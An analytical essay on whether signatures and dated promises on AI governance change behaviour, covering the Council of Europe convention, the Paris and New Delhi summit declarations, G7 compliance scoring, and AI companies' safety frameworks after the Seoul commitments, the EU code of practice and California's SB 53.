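The Council of Europe's AI convention has not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists signatures by 20 states and the EU but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification doesn't count towards those three.

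The convention may also be shallow, even though it is binding. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's main obligations directly or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU also promised to apply the obligations to companies, but through its AI Act, which it had passed before the convention opened for signature. When the convention was signed, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", according to Eunews. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's measure, a treaty that the EU can carry out with an existing law isn't deep for the EU, although it could be for a country with no such law.

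The text was final almost four months before the ceremony in Vilnius, but the ceremony probably affected when governments signed, since ten parties are unlikely to have chosen the same Thursday independently. Later signatures and the only ratification show a similar pattern. Canada and Japan both signed on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris AI summit, and the EU ratified during a meeting of foreign ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). A government can time a signature for an event fairly easily because it needs only an authorised official to sign. Ratification often requires parliamentary approval as well, and no state has yet ratified.

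## What a public signature signals and what it changes

A government can sign a declaration whether or not it intends to carry it out. Other governments can learn about its intentions from the signature only if a government that planned to ignore the declaration would have been less likely to sign.

### When signing tells others anything

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) argues that leaders can make a promise believable in two ways. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they suffer only if they don't follow through. The penalty usually comes from people at home who think less of a leader who backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

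The same distinction applies to signing a text. Suppose that being believed is worth g to a government, signing costs s at once, and breaking the promise costs k later. A government that plans to break the promise gains by signing if

g > s + k

but a government that would keep it anyway needs only g > s. If g is 3, s is 1 and k is 0, both sign. If k rises to 3, only the sincere government signs. Raising s to 4 instead would put both of them off, unless the sincere one had more to gain from being believed.

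Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 governments intend to act on a text. If all 100 sign, others learn nothing from a signature, and the chance that any particular signatory will act is still 40%. If a penalty for breaking the promise deters 54 of the 60 insincere governments from signing, 46 governments sign, and the chance rises to 40/46, or 87%.

When a declaration imposes no duties, s and k are both close to zero. Signing takes some of the sherpas' time and perhaps an argument between two ministries, and the text contains little that a government could be caught breaking. Nearly every government can therefore sign, so a signature is very weak evidence of what a government will do.

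Experiments suggest that low costs are a weakness. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek added two mechanisms to Fearon's two and tested all four. Each could make a signal more credible when the costs were high. When the costs were low, the exception was "reducible costs", which a government may later recover in part.

### Who is watching

A signature has several audiences, and they don't all have the same power to punish a government that ignores it.

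Rival states can retaliate for a broken promise only if they can tell that someone has broken it. They can't tell with most declarations, so they read a signature mainly as information about what wording a government will accept.

Voters at home can remove a leader, but few of them follow whether leaders keep the promises in a communiqué. In *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?* (1992), a study of economic summits, von Furstenberg and Daniels argue that leaders are mostly trying to win over voters rather than to be credible to each other. A leader facing high inflation may find it safer to promise to reduce it and fail than to look inactive. If so, voters are more likely to reward a leader for making a promise than to punish one for breaking it.

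Officials get less attention, but they may matter more. A sentence that a president has endorsed gives a civil servant a reason to ask for staff and money, and makes it harder for another ministry to object. This works best where somebody already has the job of following up. Kokotsis and Daniels (1999), in *G8 Summits and Compliance*, found that the United States and Canada did much better on promises about debt and aid to Russia, which their finance ministries handled, than on promises about climate and biodiversity. The environment departments were newer and had weaker procedures for carrying out what leaders had promised. (Promises about biodiversity may also have been harder to keep, so the procedures may not explain the whole difference.)

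Companies and investors want to know what governments will do about regulation and money, and a treaty can help them predict it. One explanation is that governments accept the International Monetary Fund's rules against currency restrictions to reassure markets that doubt them. An AI declaration gives investors much less information. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the news for investors was President Macron's announcement of €109 billion in private investment, which didn't depend on anyone signing the declaration.

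### The refusals in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris declaration. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that China and the EU signed it. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories. *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (Wildeford) lists Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines among the other governments that had endorsed the Bletchley declaration but did not sign in Paris.

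The text imposed no burden, so neither country can have refused to sign in order to avoid one. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes the version that leaked before the summit as vague and without firm commitments. Because signing would have been easy and refusing mildly embarrassed the host, an ally of both countries, the refusals were more informative than the signatures.

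A British government spokesperson said Britain didn't sign because the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal well enough with harder questions about national security. The spokesperson also said Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. Asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position".

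People have to infer more of the American reasons for not signing. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he wasn't there to talk about AI safety, and he attacked what he called "excessive regulation" by the EU, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). RUSI cites a report in the Times that the US had wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations, and notes widespread speculation that the US also disliked the language about diversity and inclusion. The final text does not seem to have met these conditions. Its title calls for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the opening paragraph commits the signatories to speeding up progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

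Observers read the British refusal in at least three ways:

- The fact-checking organisation Full Fact said that Britain was undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI, as CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported.
- Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* put it down to alignment with the US, together with an existing preference about regulation.
- Wildeford was glad that both countries had refused, because the text left out the risks from advanced AI that France itself had acknowledged at Bletchley.

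The British explanation is plausible. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits a concern with national security. But governments often sign texts they find too weak, and Britain may have found it easier to refuse on principle when the United States was refusing too. Britain could have had both motives, and its refusal alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

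The refusals also show that a signature can mean different things to different governments. The US apparently thought the declaration had too much in it, while Britain complained that it had too little. Someone who knew only that neither had signed would probably have guessed that the two governments agreed.

### What the American endorsement in New Delhi shows

A year later, the same American administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The administration had never rejected all joint texts on AI, so this endorsement does not by itself show that the US had returned to international cooperation. In June 2025, four months after Paris, President Trump accepted a statement on AI at the summit of the G7 (seven large industrial democracies and the EU) in Kananaskis, Canada. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counts 47 commitments in the statement, only eight of which recognised any risks.

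The wording of the texts explains the change at least as well as a shift in policy does. The administration refused a text with language it disliked and endorsed two that emphasised the benefits of AI. Relations with the host may have mattered too.

The US refusal to sign in Paris makes its New Delhi endorsement slightly more informative, because the US had shown that it would turn down a harmless text over its wording. The endorsement is therefore decent evidence that the US found nothing objectionable in the New Delhi declaration and didn't mind appearing on the same list as China. It isn't evidence that the US planned to do anything differently, since a government with no such plans could have signed just as easily.

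### How factions used the Bonn summit of 1978

Ministers in the same government disagree, though the discussion so far has treated each government as having a single intention. An international agreement can change which ministers win. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreign governments and with their own parties, ministries and interest groups at the same time. A deal has to be acceptable at both levels.

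His main example is the economic summit in Bonn in July 1978. The world economy was recovering poorly from the first oil shock. The United States wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, which would increase demand for everyone's exports. The Germans and Japanese replied that careful countries shouldn't have to rescue careless ones, and the Germans complained that the Americans were importing too much oil. American price controls kept domestic oil cheap, and Congress was blocking President Carter's energy programme.

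The leaders agreed on a package:

| Leader | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Helmut Schmidt, Germany | Extra fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output | Carried out |
| Jimmy Carter, United States | Free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980 | Carter decided in April 1979 to free them gradually by October 1981; Reagan ended the last controls in January 1981 |
| Takeo Fukuda, Japan | New efforts to reach 7% growth | Japan adopted more stimulus, but growth fell short of 7% |

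France and Britain also stopped resisting the trade talks then under way, and the US made a general promise to fight inflation. Putnam says governments carried out nearly all of the package.

In each country, an influential minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Officials in Schmidt's office and the economics ministry privately favoured a stimulus, partly because an election was due in 1980, but the finance ministry, the central bank and a coalition partner opposed it. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant and, in Putnam's account, "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately supported. In Japan, the trade ministry and some politicians used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. American negotiators sometimes invited foreign governments to press them harder about oil.

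A hypothetical cabinet shows how a package can do this. Four of its ten ministers want a stimulus and six don't. Two of those six dislike deficits but care more about getting the Americans to import less oil. The stimulus loses six to four on its own, but if it is tied to an American promise to import less oil, those two ministers vote for it and it wins six to four, although nobody has changed their mind about deficits.

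Putnam claims that the governments would very probably not have adopted these policies on the same scale, or at the same time, without the international agreement. He acknowledges that this is harder to establish than whether they carried out the policies. The evidence comes largely from people who took part, and some of them had reasons to exaggerate the foreign pressure. A disgruntled official in Japan's finance ministry, which had lost the argument, attributed the decision 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to internal politics. An official from the trade ministry, which had won, guessed fifty-fifty. The American evidence is stronger, because supporters and opponents of freeing oil prices agree that the promise made in Bonn was central to the administration's debate the following winter.

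Critics have mostly questioned whether the package was good economic policy. Germany's stimulus took effect around the time of the second oil shock in 1979, and many Germans later blamed it for inflation and a trade deficit. That doesn't refute Putnam, who was asking how the deal became politically possible, but a summit can change what governments do for the worse.

Bonn is also unusual. Putnam calls it the clearest example yet of a summit that left everyone happier than when they arrived, so it shows what is possible at a summit, not what is typical. The package worked because each concession depended on the others, and none of the AI declarations contains an exchange like this. A science minister who wants more money for testing AI models can tell colleagues that the prime minister has signed a declaration about safety, but not that another country will withdraw something valuable if they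 refuse the money.

### Measuring whether leaders keep their promises

Von Furstenberg and Daniels were the first to measure compliance with economic summit promises systematically. They took the declarations of the first 15 summits, from 1975 to 1989, and found 209 undertakings specific enough to score. Each score is the change a country achieved divided by the change it promised, limited to a range of −1 to 1. If a country at 3% growth promises 5% and reaches 4%, it scores 0.5. If growth falls to 2% instead, it scores −0.5.

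The average was 0.317, so leaders delivered a little under a third of what they had promised. That is clearly better than zero, but scores varied widely. Energy promises averaged 0.67, while the 84 promises to reduce inflation, the largest group, averaged 0.22. Britain scored 0.41 and France 0.24, although a gap this size could easily be chance. Promises about measures that governments control directly, such as budgets, did no better than the others.

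The economists declined to say whether the positive average came from effort the summits inspired or from leaders correctly forecasting changes that were coming anyway.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored a selection of each summit's promises every year since 1996, and its figures look far better. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gives G7 members a compliance rate of 92% on the promises assessed from the summit in Apulia, Italy. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives a rate of 80% for the following year's summit.

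AI promises score especially well, but few have been assessed. Kirton, who directs the group, gives an average of 92% for AI since 2018, against 78% for all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. The AI average covers four of the 57 AI promises that leaders made between 2018 and 2024. Adding one from Apulia (94%) and two from Kananaskis (88% each) brings it to 91% for seven. *G7 France*, a volume prepared for the 2026 summit in Évian, gives an average of only 74% for a wider group of 22 promises on digital subjects, AI and quantum technology.

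### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap between 32% and 80% is just a difference in units. The Toronto researchers give each member −1 for failing to comply, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and +1 for full compliance. They then convert the average into a percentage:

percentage = 100 × (score + 1) / 2

A country that has partly kept every promise gets 50%, as does one that has fully kept half of its promises and done nothing about the rest. The older average of 0.317 would be 66% on this scale.

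| Study | Promises scored | Average, −1 to +1 | Converted to a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Furstenberg and Daniels, 1975–89 | 209, on the economy, trade and energy | 0.32 | 66% |
| Kokotsis and Kirton, 1988–95 (US and Canada only) | 83, on environment and development | 0.43 | 72% |
| G7 Research Group, Apulia 2024 | 20 of 469 | 0.83 | 92% |
| G7 Research Group, Kananaskis 2025 | 20 of 148 | 0.61 | 80% |

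The rest of the gap doesn't prove that leaders have become more honest. Kokotsis and Daniels warn against direct comparisons even between the first two studies, because one used the whole range of scores and the other used only three values.

The later scores also measure something different. The early study mostly compared results, such as the inflation rate, with the result promised. The Toronto researchers look mainly at what governments do. Suppose a government promises to bring inflation down from 6% to 4%, adopts several measures, and inflation rises to 7%. It gets −0.5 under the first method, but could get 0 or even +1 for its efforts under the second. Their rules, in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), allow a promise that a government fulfils by chance to count as compliance, and don't require the summit to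 have caused the action. (The rules aren't uniformly generous. If the researchers search thoroughly and find no evidence either way, the government gets −1.)

The researchers pick about 20 promises each year, mainly for importance and balance between subjects. Secondarily, they can consider whether a government could comply within a year and whether reliable information is available. Both of these secondary criteria could favour promises that are easier to keep, although the manual doesn't show how often they determine the choice.

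### How easy promises raise the score

Suppose that governments keep 95% of the promises that require nothing new and 50% of those that require a real change. If a summit produces ten of each, governments will keep 72.5% of them on average. If the leaders replace five of the hard promises with easy ones, that share rises to almost 84%, but the average number of real changes falls from 5 to 2.5.

Several of the AI promises look easy to keep. In 2019 the leaders said they would "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and scored 100%. At Kananaskis they promised to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI, which a government could do by leaving an existing programme alone. Most of the governments also had economic reasons for promoting AI. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, point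 out that the Kananaskis discussions mostly left out the governance of the most capable models. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how governments would treat a promise to restrain AI developers.

The lowest score at Kananaskis, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for a critical minerals market, with minimum criteria for taking part. The promise required a specific document that didn't yet exist, so it was relatively hard to satisfy with general activity.

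The G7 Research Group has tested whether easy promises raise its compliance scores, and found the opposite. *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) reports interim compliance of 78% for the ambitious promises from Kananaskis and 35% for the unambitious ones. These figures can't both be ordinary averages. If the 12 ambitious promises averaged 78% and all 20 averaged 75%, as Kirton also reports, the other eight must have averaged about 70%. The 35% may already include a deduction for low ambition.

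That leaves a difference of about eight points. The test measures ambition by the verb, counting "promote" and "adopt" as ambitious but not "sustain", "support" or "develop a roadmap". So a promise to promote something a government already promotes counts as more ambitious than a promise to develop a difficult roadmap. The test shows that compliance is slightly higher for promises with strong verbs, but it doesn't show that compliance is higher for demanding promises.

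A better test compares the promise with what people expected to happen anyway. Von Furstenberg and Daniels did this in a later study, using economic forecasts published around the time of each summit. Kokotsis and Daniels report that the promises went beyond the forecasts, and that compliance was positive but low. Most AI policies have no equivalent forecast, but researchers could record each government's existing plans before a summit and score only what the summit added.

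### Whether agreements constrain governments or sort them

Even if compliance could be measured perfectly, the governments that signed might be only those that were going to comply anyway. Political scientists have debated this problem in detail for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, for instance by stopping importers from buying foreign currency. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after controlling for the economic and political differences she could measure.

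Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalyzed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. She found that the main change came before the signature. Beginning about four years before countries accepted the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The Fund encouraged countries to sign once they had largely removed their restrictions, so the signature partly certified what they had already done. She compares this to testing a drug by letting people decide whether to take it.

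The estimates shrink as researchers allow for more of this sorting. In the raw data, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for other countries, a gap of 50 points. With Simmons's controls, the largest estimated effect falls to 27 points. Von Stein also tried to allow for causes that can't be observed directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and estimated an effect of about 13 points. She concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

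Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both sort governments and constrain them. If breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation, governments that expect to break it will tend not to sign, so a treaty with some force should also produce sorting. They also argued that countries may have removed restrictions early because they wanted to sign, which would mean the treaty partly caused the earlier change.

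Their other objections were statistical. When they removed only the correction for hidden causes from von Stein's model, the estimated effect in the year after a country's last restrictions rose from 12.9 points to 16.4. Most of the gap between 12.9 and 27 points therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time. They then matched signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed, and got an effect close to the original one.

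The reply substantially weakens the claim that the treaty hardly mattered, but compliance rates are still poor evidence of the treaty's effect. Both sides agree that countries didn't sign at random, and reasonable statistical choices can halve or double the estimated effect. The argument about early compliance is also hard to settle, because a country that dropped its restrictions under pressure from the Fund would look the same in the data as one that dropped them in order to sign.

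A summit declaration is less likely than Article VIII to have constrained governments. Simmons and Hopkins attribute a treaty's force partly to the political support a government needs to ratify it and partly to the expectation that states keep treaties. A declaration needs no ratification and creates no such expectation. It may not even distinguish governments that intend to act from those that don't, because both have little reason not to sign.

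The clearest test of whether a promise constrains a government comes when the government no longer wants to keep it. The Apulia promises came close to such a test, because the United States changed presidents halfway through the assessment. The US score fell from 95% in December 2024 to 75% the following May, while every other member's score rose or stayed the same. President Biden's signature evidently didn't hold his successor to the whole list. But the US still got full marks for its promise to work towards AI that "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work", even though it refused to sign the Paris declaration on inclusive AI during the period assessed.

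## How dated commitments work on AI companies

A company can act on a promise more easily than a government can, because it doesn't need a parliament or a coalition partner to agree, but it can also drop one more easily. In connection with the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

### The terms of the Seoul promise

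AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. It asked each company to:

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how it chose them
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- say what it would do if a model reached them, which in the extreme meant not developing or deploying the model at all.

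The companies also promised to report publicly on how they were carrying this out, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Outsiders could easily check whether a company had a framework but not whether it was adequate, because each company chose its own thresholds and the text named nobody to judge them. The text also included a clause that became important later, which let companies' approaches "evolve" provided that they explained the changes in public.

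The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first signers as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added names as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the frameworks were due.

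### Who published, and when

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) points out that three of the 16 companies had detailed policies before they promised to write them. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped to popularise the idea of such policies in 2023. The groups below follow its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the companies that have published one.

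| When | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| 3–10 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) |
| By March 2025 | NVIDIA |
| Published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

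In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with frameworks that met its definition, and three of those had published theirs before the summit. By March 2025, the count had risen to twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Publication dates cluster heavily just before the second summit. Excluding NVIDIA, whose exact date is unclear, eight companies published frameworks between the two summits, and six of them did so in the last eight of the 265 days. If the companies had published at an even rate over the period, about 0.24 frameworks would be expected in those eight days (8 × 8/265).

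Bunching of this kind is what the deadline effect predicts, but some companies may have finished earlier and waited for the audience in Paris. That can't be true of xAI, which published a document marked as a draft and promised to finish it within three months. It would hardly have done this if it had been sitting on a completed policy. (The final version took six months. No summit was waiting for it.)

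The companies that published nothing include all three Chinese signers, but also Inflection and Mistral, whose home country hosted the Paris summit. A dated promise does little if the company changes its business before the date. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said in the British press release that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework in France, but by then Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff, and the company was moving away from building the most capable models.

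### An earlier request, before Bletchley

In September 2023 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had done so by 27 October, five days before the summit opened.

These companies answered within weeks because they could mostly describe what they were already doing. Anthropic had published its policy in September. The day before the British release, OpenAI announced that it would write one, and it did so in December.

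Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are more useful for judging the Seoul commitments. They answered the British request for policies in October 2023 with descriptions, and didn't publish frameworks of the Seoul kind until February 2025, after promising to do so by a set date. All three published within a week of each other. Other things changed in those months too, and European regulation was getting closer, but it would be an odd coincidence if the three had independently been ready in the same week.

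The Bletchley summit's plan for testing new models was also a promise, but it had no date. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to the plan had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed such tests later that year, so the promise wasn't empty. But for months nobody could say that a company was late, because the plan had set no deadline.

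### What the frameworks contain

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signers nine days after the Paris summit opened. It found that ten had failed to fulfil at least one part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−.

METR doesn't grade frameworks, but it records which elements each one contains. In December 2025 METR still counted twelve frameworks. Comparing its lists with the terms of the Seoul promise shows how quickly the numbers fall:

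| Step | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 |
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Included capability thresholds | 9 |
| Also gave conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI gave conditions for halting deployment but not development. The table is a little unfair to some of the others, because the Seoul text allowed companies to define thresholds by something other than a model's capabilities. It may also be too favorable, since it records only whether an element is present.

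The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It gave each company between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

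Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's immaturity doesn't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. This is a serious gap because the Seoul text said it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

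(The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third with 24%. They disclose this.)

The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul average 29%, and the nine that published afterwards average 16%. The deadline may well have lowered the later scores by leading companies to write less. But the early companies also had more time to revise, and they probably published early because they cared more about the subject. Google DeepMind, one of the early three, scored 20%, no better than Meta, which published its framework in the final week before the deadline.

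None of these scores measures what companies do in practice. A company could have careful procedures and a short public document, or the reverse. Stelling and colleagues note that in July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a document reporting a model's test results), although the company's draft framework had committed it to sharing such results.

### The White House promises of 2023

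In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to start immediately, so there was no later deadline to check them against.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they didn't.

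The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on securing model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) against theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Companies probably did more to keep their commitments than these figures show. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing it. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail, and some signers, such as Palantir, mostly don't build models that need protecting. But Wang and colleagues gave credit for anything that met the wording, even if the company had been doing it all along. They recommend that future commitments require each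 company to report after, say, six months on what it did, partly so outsiders can tell whether the promise changed anything.

The 53% isn't comparable with the 12 out of 20 that published a framework after Seoul, because the White House asked for many kinds of conduct and Seoul mainly asked for a document. But the date did make the Seoul promise easier to check. Outsiders could name the companies that had defaulted within days of the deadline, while checking the White House promises took a research team, 480 separate judgements and two years.

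### What companies promised in New Delhi

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the Indian company Sarvam AI. They promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve how they test models in neglected languages and cultures.

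The first promise, to publish statistics, may have a date. *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, reports that companies will publish them by the next AI summit, in June 2027. Singh and colleagues describe the same promise without mentioning a date, as does Nolan (2026) in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The promise about languages doesn't seem to have a date.

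Even if the date is firm, it won't put much pressure on the largest signers. Anthropic had been publishing statistics on how people use its models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September, so they are promising to continue what they already do. The commitment could require more of Meta, Amazon and the smaller Indian companies.

The commitments also contained nothing about severe risks. TIME observed that they made no overt mention of earlier summits' work on the subject, so nobody used the occasion to ask the six missing companies for their frameworks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risks, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control, but none of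 this had reached the official outcome.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union tied the same kind of document to a law. From 2 August 2025, its AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025 that would explain how companies could meet these duties. Independent experts led the drafting, and close to a thousand companies, academics and campaigners took part. The European Commission published the code on 10 July, ten weeks late.

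Missing the drafting deadline did not change the legal deadline. In early July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused, which left companies 23 days to decide whether to sign the final code.

Companies could choose whether to sign it, but they had to comply with the Act either way. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, while a company that refuses has to show this by other means and can expect more questions.

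Most of the large Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Google signed but said it still worried that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required. No Chinese company was among the first signers.

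Refusing to sign the EU's code of practice had greater consequences for Meta than refusing a summit text would have, because Meta must still comply with the AI Act and make its own case to regulators that it does. It presumably judged that the code's extra detail would be a bigger burden than making that case.

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The comparison with Seoul is based on the legal texts that METR quotes.

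| | Seoul commitments | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes a framework | Companies that signed | Signers with the most capable models; others show compliance in another way | Large developers of the most capable models |
| Who sees it | The public | The EU's AI Office, in full; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public |
| Rule for changes | Give reasons publicly | Record what changed and why | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days |
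| Regular review | Continuous, with no interval | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

### Whether the law moved companies more than the summit did

The law also binds companies that ignore summit commitments. Mistral ignored the Paris date without penalty, but if one of its models is capable enough to fall under the Act's strictest duties, it will have to assess and limit severe risks. Meta must comply with the Act even if it refuses to sign the code.

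Laws also prompted at least one company to publish a new document on time. Anthropic already had the highest-scoring voluntary framework, but it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect. It evidently thought its legal duties called for something different from its voluntary commitments.

The summit did better than the law at getting companies to publish documents, at least in that first year. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and twelve in December, so the list did not grow in the first four months of European duties. There may be others that only the AI Office has seen, since the code lets companies keep most of the text private.

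Legal duties can also lead companies to make weaker commitments. California's law penalises a company for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will". xAI replaced much of its firm language with "may" in August 2025, a few weeks after signing the European safety chapter, though nobody outside the company knows whether legal risk prompted the change. The European code handles this problem better because it requires companies to follow their frameworks and also sets minimum contents for them.

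The two explanations are also hard to separate because the laws drew on the promises. Companies and METR had worked out the basic form of a safety framework in 2023, the Seoul summit spread it to a dozen developers, and European and Californian legislators then made it compulsory. Legislators could more easily require a document that the main companies had already shown they could write, so the summit may deserve part of the credit for what the laws achieved, though the idea of a safety framework predates the AI summit series.

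### How the promises changed afterwards

Keeping to a framework can become expensive years after a company publishes it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks, both revised in 2025.

xAI's draft had committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards. The final version said only that it might show them fuller versions of its publications. The draft had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and this became "may notify". The final version dropped specific capability thresholds as well. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

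Google DeepMind's new version made some of its danger levels less precise and stopped naming the internal councils that review decisions. It also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with what competitors have already released. The revision was stronger in at least one way, because it added harmful manipulation to the risks the company tracks. Neither company clearly justified the weaker passages.

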